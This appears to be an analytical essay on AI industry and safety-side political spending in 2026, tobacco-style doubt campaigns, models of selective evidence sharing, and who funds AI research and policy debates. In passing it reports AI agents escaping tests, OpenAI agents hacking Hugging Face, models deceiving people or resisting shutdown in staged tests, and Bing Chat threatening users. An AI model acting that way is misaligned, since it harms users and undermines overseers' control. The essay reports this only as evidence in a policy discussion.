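The Reform Compass' *Paying for Power* reports more than $65 million in at least four of Meta's own committees, several of which Meta never announced. One is called Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California, whose first four initials spell "Meta". White's $79 million covers only House and Senate races, so it excludes any spending by Meta's committees on state races. The donors to another group on this side, Innovation Council Action, are unknown.

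### Money for stricter rules

The largest network that wants stronger safeguards is Public First, which started a few months after Leading the Future in order to oppose it. Its parent organisation, Public First Action, is a nonprofit and can keep its donors secret. In June 2026 it said it had raised $80 million (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). Anthropic had given $20 million of that, and by November its gifts had reached $40 million. Although it campaigns for transparency, Public First Action has not said who gave the other $60 million it had raised by June.

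Public First's super PACs must name their donors. Citation Needed's *Public First* lists $1 million from Anthropic's Dario Amodei and about $2.2 million from five of the company's employees. Someone at Google DeepMind gave $250,000. Transformer also lists $50,000 from an employee of Meta's superintelligence lab, although Meta funds the opposing side.

Anthropic stipulated that its gifts to the nonprofit must not pay for elections, as Sledge (2026) notes in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. This restriction probably makes less difference than it seems to, because Anthropic's money can cover other expenses, such as campaigning on issues, which leaves more of the other donors' money for elections.

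Several smaller committees joined the same side. Tech workers back the Guardrails Alliance, which Democratic organisers founded. The cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen funds another, You Can Push Back. A third, Tomorrow Together, announced $4 million in spending in October.

Lab money in this election therefore went to both sides, not just one as the Marshall pattern would require. Donations were split even within OpenAI. Brockman and his wife were among the largest donors against stricter rules, while some employees gave to committees that supported such rules.

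### The Bores race

Alex Bores, a member of New York's state assembly, co-wrote the RAISE Act, a state law that requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. In 2026 he ran in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th Congressional District, in Manhattan. The Leading the Future network spent $8.2 million against him. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* shows that this was nearly all the network spent opposing anyone. Public First's Democratic committee spent $15 million supporting him, or 81 percent of what it spent on all candidates.

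Totals for the race depend on how the spending is counted. Sledge reports that the two networks spent $21.3 million on Bores, 42 percent of the $50.7 million they put into primaries all year. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, includes the other safety committees and arrives at $19 million for Bores and $8 million against him. By any of these counts, Bores's supporters in the AI world heavily outspent his AI-world opponents.

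On 23 June, Micah Lasher won with 39 percent of the vote and Bores came second. Lasher was the favorite, backed by $10 million from former mayor Michael Bloomberg. He had also campaigned on AI safety. In his victory speech he told the "two big AI companies" that he would not take his cues from either of them, and he later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

Neither Leading the Future nor Public First seems to have gotten a good return on its money. Leading the Future kept one advocate of regulation out of Congress, but Manhattan's voters chose another. Public First's candidate lost, though the group is likely to get much of what it wanted from the man who beat him.

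Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode AI, an AI safety advocacy group, thinks the attacks helped Bores. He said in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash lifted him to within a few thousand votes of winning. There may have been a backlash, but at least $13 million in advertising supporting him is a more obvious reason for his rise in the polls, and Calvin's explanation omits it.

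Spending on such attacks is also partly "about sending a signal to other politicians," Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg. He interprets Leading the Future's signal as a warning that anyone who pushes for AI regulation without the industry's input will become a target. If he is right, the $8.2 million could be well spent as long as legislators elsewhere dropped their own bills, even though Lasher may vote exactly as Bores would have.

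It is hard to test whether political spending scares politicians out of introducing bills, because campaign filings don't list bills that were never introduced. Not every politician was deterred. Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican who had been openly defiant on AI safety, won his race for the state Senate, according to Axios.

### How the balance changed

Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) described the groups that wanted regulation as "far behind industry fundraising" in July 2026, when the pro-AI super PAC Leading the Future held roughly $31 million for the autumn.

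However, Rogelberg cites a count from late June showing that "pro-safety" committees had already spent more than "pro-innovation" ones, nearly $28 million compared with $22 million. The difference comes from the Bores race, without which pro-safety committees had spent roughly $9 million and pro-innovation committees roughly $14 million.

By mid-October Leading the Future was in trouble. It reported no new donations for the third quarter, and an adviser to the investor Ron Conway, an early donor, said that Conway regretted giving it money. The Guardrails Alliance announced $1.65 million in new donations, and Public First gave another $3 million to a committee supporting Scott Wiener, a California politician who had written one of the first state bills on advanced AI. Hashim and Irwin think the network misjudged the voters, who wanted regulation, and underestimated how angry OpenAI's own staff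 would be. Their publication's reporting helped stir up that anger, so it is not a detached observer, but the fundraising figures come from federal filings.

Leading the Future then spent about $9 million more, mostly on seats its candidates were certain to win, bringing its final total to $37.3 million across 50 races. This is a little less than half of White's $79 million, and Public First accounts for most of the rest.

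Both networks had poor results in November. The table lists some of the races in which they or their allies spent the most or opposed each other.

| Race | What the AI committees bought | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District (Democratic primary) | Leading the Future: $8.2 million against Bores. Public First: about $15 million for him | Bores lost to another supporter of regulation |
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future: $5.2 million for Darline Graham, a Republican | Graham lost |
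| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout, a Republican, in her primary. Guardrails Alliance: $612,000 against her in the general election | Buckhout lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques, a Republican, in his primary | Marques lost the general election |
| Colorado 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans, a Republican. You Can Push Back: $977,000 for Manny Rutinel, a Democrat, in his primary | Rutinel beat Evans |

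The industry spent more to support Graham than any other candidate in a competitive general election race. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline." Even OpenAI's Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Leading the Future still backed many winners, as do most committees that support safe candidates. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, argues that spending on safe candidates buys or rewards loyalty and improves a committee's win rate. So a good win rate is poor evidence that the money changed anything. The network also made some odd choices, such as spending $200,000 on Nathaniel Moran, a congressman who had co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act.

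### Advertisements that leave out AI

Koltai analysed more than 300 of these committees' online video campaigns for the investigative group Bellingcat and found that the ads "often do not mention AI at all."

Leading the Future's two arms gave voters opposite messages about MAGA. In Utah, Think Big praised Democrat Ben McAdams because he "fought back against MAGA". In Texas, American Mission called Republican Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior". Public First's committees did the same in Texas, where their ads for Republican Carlos De La Cruz and Democrat Colin Allred were friendly or hostile to President Trump to suit the audience.

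The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that American Mission spent about $372,000 on an ad that mentioned Gober's support for technology investment to "defeat China" but did not refer explicitly to AI. Some ads did discuss AI. In Kansas, a conservative group called Alliance for a Better Future backed a losing candidate with an ad that promoted AI and warned that left-wing politicians would regulate it for their own benefit.

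Both sides had practical reasons to talk about issues other than AI. In an NBC News poll in March, 57 percent of voters said the risks of AI outweighed its benefits, so few candidates would want to appear friendly to the industry. But when the polling firm Blue Rose Research asked people how much 39 issues mattered to them, AI ranked 29th, so a promise to regulate it would please many voters but decide few votes.

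The tobacco industry's phrase "Doubt is our product" described a campaign to change what people believed about smoking. Leading the Future's ads about MAGA can't change what anyone believes about AI, so they did not create doubt about it, whatever else the group's donors have paid for.

The network resembles Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, much more than it resembles the Marshall Institute. Citation Needed describes it as explicitly copying Fairshake, with which it shares a strategist. Fairshake raises a huge sum, conspicuously punishes a few opponents and rewards allies in both parties, none of which requires scientists.

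### What the Marshall Institute bought for less

The Marshall Institute's listed donations came to $11.7 million. AI committees spent almost seven times that on one round of federal elections.

The dollars are from different years, so the gap is smaller after inflation. Doubling the institute's total as a rough adjustment gives about $23 million in 2026 dollars, which is what the two networks spent on Alex Bores. Leading the Future spent more than ExxonMobil's entire $865,000 on each of several candidates who are little known outside their districts.

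The institute's money went much further because a report is cheap to produce. A report on the sun needs a few well-known authors, a printer and someone to send it to the White House. Officials and journalists can then cite it for years whenever a rule comes up, while an attack ad in a Manhattan primary is worthless after the vote.

Adjusted for inflation, one cigarette company, R. J. Reynolds, spent more on friendly science than the $79 million that all the AI committees spent on House and Senate candidates in 2026. Seitz's programme handed out $45 million for the company in the years around 1980, which would be about $135 million today because US prices have roughly tripled. The nearest AI equivalent to this tobacco funding would be the money that labs and donors put into research, not their election spending.

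The political accounts clearly show one of the six features, a sponsor that gains from delay. Andreessen and Horowitz invest in AI companies, and Brockman helps run one. They paid for a campaign against stricter state laws. They would have had the same reason to do so whether or not AI was dangerous, so their donations show what they want from Congress but not how large the risk is.

### Companies that ask for rules

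Unlike cigarette companies in the 1960s, Anthropic says its technology could cause a catastrophe and gives millions of dollars to people who campaign for rules, even as it builds some of the most capable versions of that technology. OpenAI's leaders have taken different positions. In September, Altman endorsed Amodei's plan to slow AI development, although Brockman had helped to fund the biggest campaign against strict regulation.

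One explanation is that Anthropic means what it says. If it fears that a less careful competitor will overtake it, as Coxon said its researchers do, it would want rules that bind everyone, because only such rules would let it be careful without falling behind.

The other explanation is regulatory capture, in which regulated firms shape the rules to serve themselves, for example by shutting out smaller rivals. Citation Needed reports that critics suspect Anthropic of pushing policies that would benefit its business. Andreessen made a similar charge when he compared AI executives to bootleggers.

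Anthropic would support regulation on either account, so its donations aren't evidence for one over the other. Its record on particular bills is more useful, because a bill specifies who must comply and what it will cost them.

Wiener's 2024 California bill, Senate Bill 1047, was the first big test. It would have required developers to take precautions against catastrophic harm if their models cost more than $100 million to train. OpenAI opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes, including limits on the state's power to act against a company before any harm had happened. Wiener accepted many of them, and Anthropic then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom in tentative support of the amended bill. Newsom vetoed the bill.

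Neither explanation fits this perfectly. A company that mainly feared catastrophe might have welcomed enforcement before any harm occurred, since afterwards could be too late, though Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew enough to write such detailed rules. A company trying to shut out small rivals would have had little use for a bill that exempted them, and the version Anthropic preferred also placed lighter requirements on Anthropic itself.

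Anthropic later endorsed other California bills, including Senate Bill 53, which became law in 2025 and requires frontier developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A start-up with twenty employees has almost no duties under such a law, which weakens the simplest version of the regulatory capture argument.

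A subtler version of the argument that Anthropic benefits from regulation still holds. Anthropic was already publishing a safety plan before California required one, so the law required little new work from it and put pressure on any large competitor that had been doing less. Anthropic also sells itself as the careful company and may gain customers whenever safety is in the news. Small companies might also reasonably worry that legislators will lower the revenue threshold later.

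Before signing the RAISE Act, Governor Kathy Hochul persuaded New York's legislators to weaken its reporting requirements and reduce its penalties, which brought it closer to California's law. Leading the Future then supported the final version but still spent $8.2 million against Bores, who had wanted the stronger one. So the network will accept light rules. If regulatory capture means that regulated firms and their investors get the rules they prefer, the term fits this campaign at least as well as it fits Anthropic's.

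The two networks' public demands sound alike. Josh Vlasto, a co-founder of Leading the Future, wants a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails." Brad Carson, a former congressman who helps lead Public First, accepts that a comprehensive federal law could override state laws. They disagree about what "strong" means and whether states should be free to regulate while Congress decides. Hashim and Irwin say Leading the Future has backed overriding state laws without an equivalent federal standard, which would leave companies with fewer rules in the meantime.

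Even a proven selfish motive would not show that warnings about AI risk are false. Philip Morris, the largest US cigarette maker, supported the 2009 law that gave the Food and Drug Administration power over tobacco. Rivals called it the Marlboro Monopoly Act, because limits on advertising would make it harder for them to win customers from the leading brand. They may have been right about Philip Morris's motives, but those motives did not change the evidence that smoking causes cancer.

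A bill that burdened Anthropic more than its competitors would test the company's sincerity better than any of these. Amodei's September plan, which would put outside evaluators inside the labs, is more demanding than the state laws, but it would apply equally to every lab.

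## How funding can bend evidence without anyone lying

Funders can mislead policymakers about a scientific question even if every study they pay for or share is honest. They only have to influence which results people see, or which researchers can afford to continue their work. Three philosophers built a mathematical model of this process, inspired by the tobacco industry. The same math applies to campaigners who want to play up a danger.

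### A model with honest scientists

*How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) tests Oreskes and Conway's claim in *Merchants of Doubt* that the tobacco companies' campaign delayed regulation. Regulation might have been slow even without the campaign, because smoking was popular and the companies gave money to politicians. In a simulation, a researcher can remove the propagandist and see what changes.

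The simulated scientists compare two options, such as an old and a new medical treatment. Everyone knows that the old one works half the time. The new one in fact works slightly more often, but the scientists know only that it is either slightly better or slightly worse. The simulation runs in rounds:

1. Scientists who think the new treatment is probably better try it a fixed number of times. The others stay with the old one and learn nothing new.
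2. The scientists share their results with some or all of their colleagues. Everyone then updates by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for how far a piece of evidence should change a probability.
3. Policymakers, who start out sceptical and run no trials, hear from some of the scientists and update in the same way.
4. A propagandist, who can see every scientist's results, sends the policymakers extra evidence to make them prefer the old treatment.

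The propagandist can use two strategies. In selective sharing, the propagandist passes on genuine studies by independent scientists, but only those in which the new treatment did badly. In biased production, the propagandist runs new trials with proper methods and publishes only those with convenient results.

Both strategies can work extremely well. Under many of the settings Weatherall and colleagues tried, the scientists became almost certain that the new treatment was better while the policymakers became almost certain it was worse. Without the propagandist, the policymakers' beliefs lagged only slightly behind the scientists'.

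### Six unlucky studies

Chance produces misleading results that a propagandist can use, especially in small studies. Suppose a new treatment works 55 percent of the time. About 26 percent of studies with ten patients will still show it working for fewer than half of them. That share falls to about 13 percent with a hundred patients and to less than 0.1 percent with a thousand.

Suppose a reader starts out thinking the true rate is equally likely to be 55 or 45 percent. Each success multiplies the odds in favor of 55 percent by 11/9, and each failure multiplies them by 9/11. A study with four successes and six failures therefore multiplies the odds by (9/11)², or about 0.67. Six such studies lower the odds from 1 to about 0.09, a probability of 8 percent. The reader has done the arithmetic correctly but is now 92 percent sure that the rate is 45 percent, which is false.

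A propagandist would have to look through about 23 studies to find six at least this bad. A reader who saw all 23 would typically end up about 99 percent sure of the truth.

In the full model, policymakers also hear from some scientists directly, and this honest evidence counteracts the propaganda. Suppose 20 scientists each try the new treatment on ten patients in every round. On average, each study has one more success than failures, but the propagandist can collect about 16 surplus failures from the studies where failures outnumber successes. A policymaker who hears directly from ten of the scientists will therefore drift towards the wrong answer. Hearing from 16 is just enough to reverse the drift. If each study has a hundred patients, hearing from two is enough.

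Small studies help the propagandist most when the two treatments are similarly effective. If policymakers still listen to the same number of scientists, hiring more mostly gives the propagandist more unlucky results to choose from. The propagandist also benefits because a policymaker may hear about the same bad study twice and count it twice. When Weatherall and colleagues removed the double counting, the propagandist was weaker but the overall pattern remained.

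Biased production works best when the propagandist divides the budget into the smallest possible studies. The table shows what a propagandist could expect from 1,000 patients if the new treatment works 55 percent of the time.

| Patients per study | Number of studies | Chance that a study shows under half successes | Convenient studies to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 45% | 450 |
| 10 | 100 | 26% | 26 |
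| 100 | 10 | 13% | 1 |
| 1,000 | 1 | Under 0.1% | Almost certainly none |

In the top row, the propagandist could publish 450 studies in which the treatment never worked. No journal would accept a study of one patient as a trial, but a series of small trials has a milder version of the same effect.

Weatherall and colleagues argue that selective sharing is often the better strategy, particularly when many scientists are working on a hard problem. Other people fund the studies, and readers can't dismiss the results as industry research.

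The model also includes journalists who mean no harm. A "fair" journalist reports one result for each side in every round. The policymakers still move towards the truth, because results that favor the better treatment are stronger on average, but in many cases much more slowly than if the journalist had picked two results at random. Fair reporting never made their beliefs more accurate. This supports Oreskes and Conway's complaint about balanced coverage of climate change, at least where one side has better evidence.

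### A funder who wants alarm

The same calculation works in reverse. Suppose a new product harms 45 percent of its users and the product it replaces harms 50 percent. A charity that believes the new product is dangerous passes on only the ten-user studies in which six or more people came to harm. After seeing six studies with six harms each, a reader who started at even odds would be 92 percent confident that the true rate is 55 percent rather than 45. The reader is misled even if the charity sincerely thinks the other studies missed something.

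Someone who reported only the tests in which AI models deceived people could make deception look more common than it is. A lab that reported only the tests its models passed could make it look rarer.

But selective sharing can't mislead people about whether something has ever happened. One well-documented case of an AI agent escaping from a test proves that agents can escape, however many uneventful tests went unreported. The best-established findings about AI risk are mostly of this kind, so they are fairly safe from selective sharing. It can much more easily distort claims about how common or serious the behaviour is.

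Having propagandists on both sides could even help. If one shared every study with under half successes and the other shared every study with over half, a reader who followed both would miss only the ties, which favor neither side. This wouldn't help a reader who trusted only one of them.

### What the model leaves out

In the model, large studies defeat the propagandist because repeated trials reveal the true rate. Nobody can run repeated trials of an AI catastrophe, so researchers have to rely on proxies, such as laboratory tests and incidents with existing systems. A thousand tests could establish very precisely how often an AI system resists being shut down in a staged scenario, but people could still disagree about whether a more capable system would escape human control, even if neither side hid any studies.

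The model's policymakers also ignore who sent them a study, whereas a real official might discount anything that came from a company. Weatherall and colleagues suggest that adjusting for unreliable sources could help, but they warn that some reasonable-looking ways of doing so can leave a community permanently polarised.

The model's simulated scientists publish everything, but AI companies can withhold much of what they know. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) applies the ideas behind the model, which O'Connor helped build, to technology companies. Company scientists generally sign non-disclosure agreements and need approval to publish. The article compares this to a world in which only oil and gas companies had data on how fossil fuels affect the climate, and had convincing legal reasons to keep it private.

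Most of the article's examples concern social media, and some are disputed. Four Meta employees gave Congress documents to support their allegation that the company had hidden research on risks to children, including in virtual reality. Meta replied that any deletions would have been made to protect minors' privacy.

Other examples involve no secrecy. When Meta's researchers measured the benefits of its products for wellbeing, they counted a result as significant if chance alone would produce one like it less than 10 percent of the time. A collaboration on the 2020 election used a stricter test, which corrected for the number of questions it examined. People who stopped using the platform voted for Donald Trump 2.6 percent less, and the collaboration judged this difference not significant, though it would have passed Meta's test for benefits. Correcting for many comparisons is good practice,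 but it is a problem to use a strict standard for possible harms and a lenient one for benefits.

Frontier labs publish some embarrassing results, including escapes by their own agents. But outsiders can't see how many tests the labs ran, so they can't tell whether they have seen all the results or only a selection.

### Choosing the researchers

A funder can also bend the evidence by choosing which scientists to support. Weatherall and colleagues describe "industrial selection", in which companies fund scientists whose methods already tend to give answers that suit the company. The scientists don't have to change their minds, but the money lets them publish more and train more students, so their methods become more common.

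Drugs for irregular heartbeats are an example. Some researchers judged these drugs by whether they made the heartbeat regular, which was supposed to indicate that they prevented heart failure, and found that the drugs worked very well. Industry paid for these studies but not for ones that counted deaths. Studies that counted deaths later showed that the drugs substantially increased them.

The closest detailed measurements for technology come from research on social media. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 articles in *Science*, *Nature* and related journals. In 49 percent of them, at least one author had recently worked for, collaborated with or received money from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. Fewer than half of those articles disclosed the connection.

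Only 21 percent of the 1,210 authors had any of these ties, and the top tenth of authors accounted for 79 percent of the total, measured in years of support from each company. Articles about users sharing misinformation had more ties than expected, while articles about how the platforms work had fewer. Selection would produce this pattern, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues can't show that the companies caused it. Researchers who study how users behave may have more reason to ask a platform for data.

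### Who pays for AI research

Abdalla and Abdalla (2021), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, were among the first to measure industry ties among AI academics. The title refers to Project Whitecoat, a tobacco industry effort to recruit scientists. They looked up the computer science professors at Stanford, Berkeley, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Toronto. Among those whose funding they could determine, 52 percent had at some point received a grant or award directly from a large technology company. The share rose to 84 percent when they also counted past jobs, internships and graduate funding.

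For professors who had published on the ethics of AI, the two figures were 58 and 97 percent. The 97 percent is 32 of 33 people, and one internship years earlier was enough to be included.

Abdalla and Abdalla could not determine the funding of many professors. Of all the professors on the four faculties, including those, 29 percent had definitely received direct funding and 47 percent had some known tie. They also chose elite universities, where company money is probably easier to get. They did not claim that the companies intended to influence anyone.

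Far fewer individual papers acknowledge company money. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, analysed about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. The share that acknowledged industry funding rose from under 2 percent in 2015 to 11 percent in 2020, then fell to 9 percent in 2022. Between 2018 and 2022, public bodies and nonprofits funded about 51 percent of papers. These figures don't contradict the earlier ones, because a professor who once accepted a Google grant may write dozens of papers without Google's money. They are minimums, since some authors leave funders out of their acknowledgements. The data end just as ChatGPT appeared.

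Companies now influence the field more by hiring researchers than by giving them grants. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, tracked 42,000 AI researchers over two decades and found that industry increasingly attracts the younger ones. The top 1 percent of industry scientists who publish now earn $1.5 million more than their academic counterparts. According to *Attention and Money Is All You Need*, the Becker Friedman Institute's summary of the work, large established companies increasingly dominate US AI research, which universities used to lead. A company that can hire a professor's best students and decide which of their results to publish doesn't have to persuade the professor.

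### Who pays for AI safety research

Philanthropists pay for much of the research on catastrophic AI risk done outside the labs, and Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gives more than all the others. According to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, it began as a way for Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, to give away his Facebook fortune. It was funding AI safety before OpenAI or Anthropic existed.

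*We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to AI safety and related work in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track to exceed $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August alone, more than twice what R. J. Reynolds gave researchers through Seitz's whole programme, even after adjusting for inflation.

The *AI safety funder bulletin* compares the main donors. Many of its figures are best guesses from public information, and it counts some money twice because funders also give through one another.

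| Funder | Given to AI safety in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |

Coefficient Giving provided nearly three quarters of the 2025 total in the bulletin. Its share should fall to a little over half in 2026, partly because the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is starting to give.

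When one funder is this large, its judgement can shape a whole field. Besides choosing among applications, Coefficient Giving's grantmakers increasingly identify a gap, find someone to found an organisation that would fill it, and help that person get started, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a 2026 recruitment post by one of its staff. The post says a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. Coefficient Giving says a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it.

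These practices clearly influence who gets funded and what they study, but it is harder to say whether they also influence what researchers conclude. A cancer charity mostly funds people who think cancer is worth curing, and nobody considers their results suspect for that reason. But the seriousness of AI risk is one of the questions being studied, and a researcher who concluded that it was negligible might struggle to get another grant from a funder whose strategy assumes otherwise. Some of the money also pays for work that could support either conclusion. Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, is receiving $68 million over three years, and its data would be just as useful to someone arguing that progress had slowed.

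Comparing studies of the same question by researchers with different funders can reveal such a bias. Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that scientists with tobacco funding were less likely to find a link between secondhand smoke and lung cancer. A similar comparison for AI would need people with different funders to run the same tests on the same models and publish the results, whatever they found.

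Stan (2026) argues in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that outside scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on the value of those companies, which affects donors' wealth. For example, Redwood Research, which helped investigate how OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, is receiving more than $70 million from Coefficient Giving over two years. Coefficient Giving's chief executive expected AI fortunes to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI sold shares to the public.

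Anthropic went public in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders say they will give away 80 percent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the initial price (Pollard 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). Nobody knows how much of this will go to AI safety, and groups working on causes such as global health and animal welfare also hope for a share.

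Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that established donors such as Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, who funds the Survival and Flourishing Fund, are heavily invested in AI. If so, much of the money for studying AI's dangers would depend on AI companies doing well, and these donors might prefer research that makes AI safer to campaigns that would stop it. However, Tallinn lists speed limits and off-switches for AI among the things he wants to fund.

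## The charge that doubt about AI risk is manufactured

In June 2026 Build American AI, the nonprofit arm of the Leading the Future network, admitted that one of its contractors had been running anonymous social media accounts about AI. That was deception, and AI investors had helped fund the network behind it. Critics of the industry usually go further and say that doubt about AI risk is manufactured, as the tobacco companies' doubt about smoking was, but much of the doubt about AI risk predates the industry money.

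### A forecast from 2018

The charge began as a forecast in a 2018 paper on the politics of superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. The paper described how companies might one day use scepticism about superintelligence as cigarette makers had used scepticism about the link between smoking and cancer. Its main distinction is between intellectual scepticism, which aims to understand the question better, and politicised scepticism, which has another aim, such as stopping a regulation. The two overlap, because an insincere company can use a sincere sceptic's arguments.

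There was little politicised scepticism to find in 2018. Sceptics ran no advertising campaigns and rarely attacked the people they disagreed with. One of them had quoted a comparison between Donald Trump and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who warns about superintelligence, and then apologised for it in print. The paper still gave several reasons to think a campaign on the tobacco model could happen and would work:

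- Some of the world's largest companies were trying to build general AI, and they would have a motive to fight regulation once their profits depended on it.
- Many of the people who understood the technology best were also building it, as if the agronomists who grow tobacco had been the experts on cancer.
- Many academic AI researchers were already sceptical without any industry money, which would make them more persuasive.
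- Nobody can test a machine that doesn't exist, so the uncertainty would last.

Eight years later, the forecast looks about half right. The money and the personal attacks have both arrived. But the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic say publicly that superintelligence could be extremely dangerous, rather than paying scientists to call it harmless. The 2018 paper had allowed for this too, since a company might express concern to look responsible and so avoid regulation. This makes the forecast hard to prove wrong, because it fits both denial and alarm.

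The academics' scepticism also weakens the charge, because companies can't have manufactured doubts that researchers held before any company had a reason to pay for them. In 2009, six years before OpenAI existed, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence asked a panel of experts to consider whether people might lose control of intelligent machines. The panel reported overall scepticism about both an "intelligence explosion" and large-scale loss of control.

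In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021), a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, quotes that panel but takes a much harsher view of people who agree with it. He compares "AI risk denial" to climate denial and defines it as dismissal or unwarranted doubt that contradicts the scientific consensus on AI risk. He mainly means the consensus of the AI safety community, supported by open letters with thousands of signatures. He regards most other AI researchers as the wrong experts, since knowing how to build AI is different from knowing how to make it safe. However, as with the surveys of risk specialists, agreement within this community is partly a result of who chose to join it.

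Yampolskiy reserves "denial" for people who reject the risks of existing systems. He uses "sceptics" for those who doubt the danger of future superintelligent AI, because the evidence for that danger is weaker and nobody can test it yet. This is a large concession, since most of the dispute about extinction concerns such future systems.

His explanation of the doubters is partly financial. He argues that researchers whose salaries, reputations and stock options depend on unobstructed AI development will find it hard to accept that their product is unsafe, and he cites tobacco and oil companies as precedents. This may well be true of some individuals. If it explained doubt in general, frontier labs should be full of sceptics, but more than a thousand lab employees signed July's warning about automated AI research, and some of the best-known doubters are professors.

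### Waiting for evidence

A more careful version of the charge concerns the phrase "evidence-based AI policy". Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, AI researchers who want more regulation, argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that governments will neglect certain dangers if they insist on strong evidence before they act.

Their argument starts with the sources of evidence. Companies know most about their own systems and choose what to disclose. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, a chatbot that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problems but didn't publish a report on their causes, which other researchers could have learned from. Some effects of AI are also much harder to measure than others. For instance, testers can easily catch a model insulting an ethnic group but may miss a subtler bias in how it describes people.

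Rare disasters are harder still, because the evidence looks reassuring until one happens. The space shuttle Challenger had flown successfully nine times before it was destroyed during its 1986 launch, and Casper and colleagues think those successes helped engineers neglect safety warnings. A government that waited for direct evidence of an AI catastrophe would be in a similar position.

Ordinary legal caution makes the problem worse. Casper and colleagues quote advice warning companies that an opposing lawyer might one day show a jury an engineer's email reporting a design flaw. A firm that follows this advice avoids creating the evidence that policymakers are waiting for. If nobody has to produce evidence, a rule that evidence must come first favors doing nothing, whether or not the product is safe.

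Casper and colleagues therefore divide regulation into two kinds. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, while process rules limit how they go about it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt a process rule sooner, because the rule would improve that understanding.

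Casper and colleagues list fifteen such measures. For example, developers would have to register their most advanced systems with the government, arrange outside risk assessments, document how to shut a system down, and report serious incidents. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine and the United States only one, a government institute for AI safety.

### The case for a high standard

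The article that Casper and colleagues criticise most is *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), by Rishi Bommasani, Fei-Fei Li and fifteen other researchers. Bommasani, Li and colleagues argue that policy should follow scientific understanding, and that the evidence for a risk should meet a high standard if the policy is "highly committal". A ban on a type of model could be expensive and hard to reverse, so it makes sense to ask for more evidence before passing one than before requiring a company to fill in a form.

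They also want research on marginal risk, the danger that AI adds to what people can already do. Suppose a chatbot gives a would-be poisoner only the information he could find in a library. Restricting it would then inconvenience honest users and protect nobody. If the chatbot instead coaches him through the steps where amateurs usually fail, the marginal risk is large and the case for a restriction is much stronger. The question of whether AI is "dangerous" is too vague to distinguish these two cases.

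Bommasani, Li and colleagues end by proposing four milestones: a classification of the risks, research on the marginal risk of each, a classification of possible policies, and a blueprint that matches policies to different social conditions. The blueprint could answer the complaint about delay, because it would let governments decide in advance which evidence should lead to which rule.

Casper and colleagues find the milestones easy to agree with but too vague for anyone to tell when they have been reached. A large public database of AI risks already existed when the article appeared, and they can't see what would count as a classification if that doesn't. The criticism is fair. People who ask for more evidence are being honest if they can describe what would be enough, but the request starts to look like a delaying tactic if nothing would satisfy them.

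Some other requests do badly on that test. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote in 2024 that governments should depart from existing regulation only "once we understand the marginal risks" of AI. In the passage that Casper and colleagues quote, he didn't say how much understanding would be enough. His firm would benefit from a long wait. Narayanan and Kapoor have argued that estimating the probability of catastrophe from very advanced AI isn't meaningful, because there is no past data to calibrate the predictions. That is a serious point about probabilities, but applied strictly to regulation, it would rule out acting on any danger until it had a precedent. This is presumably why they put so much emphasis on making society resilient instead.

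Scientists also normally ask for evidence when a claim isn't established. The tobacco companies were dishonest in doing so because researchers had already shown that smoking causes cancer, and the companies knew it. AI researchers disagree widely about the chance of catastrophe, so asking for better evidence is consistent with the state of the field.

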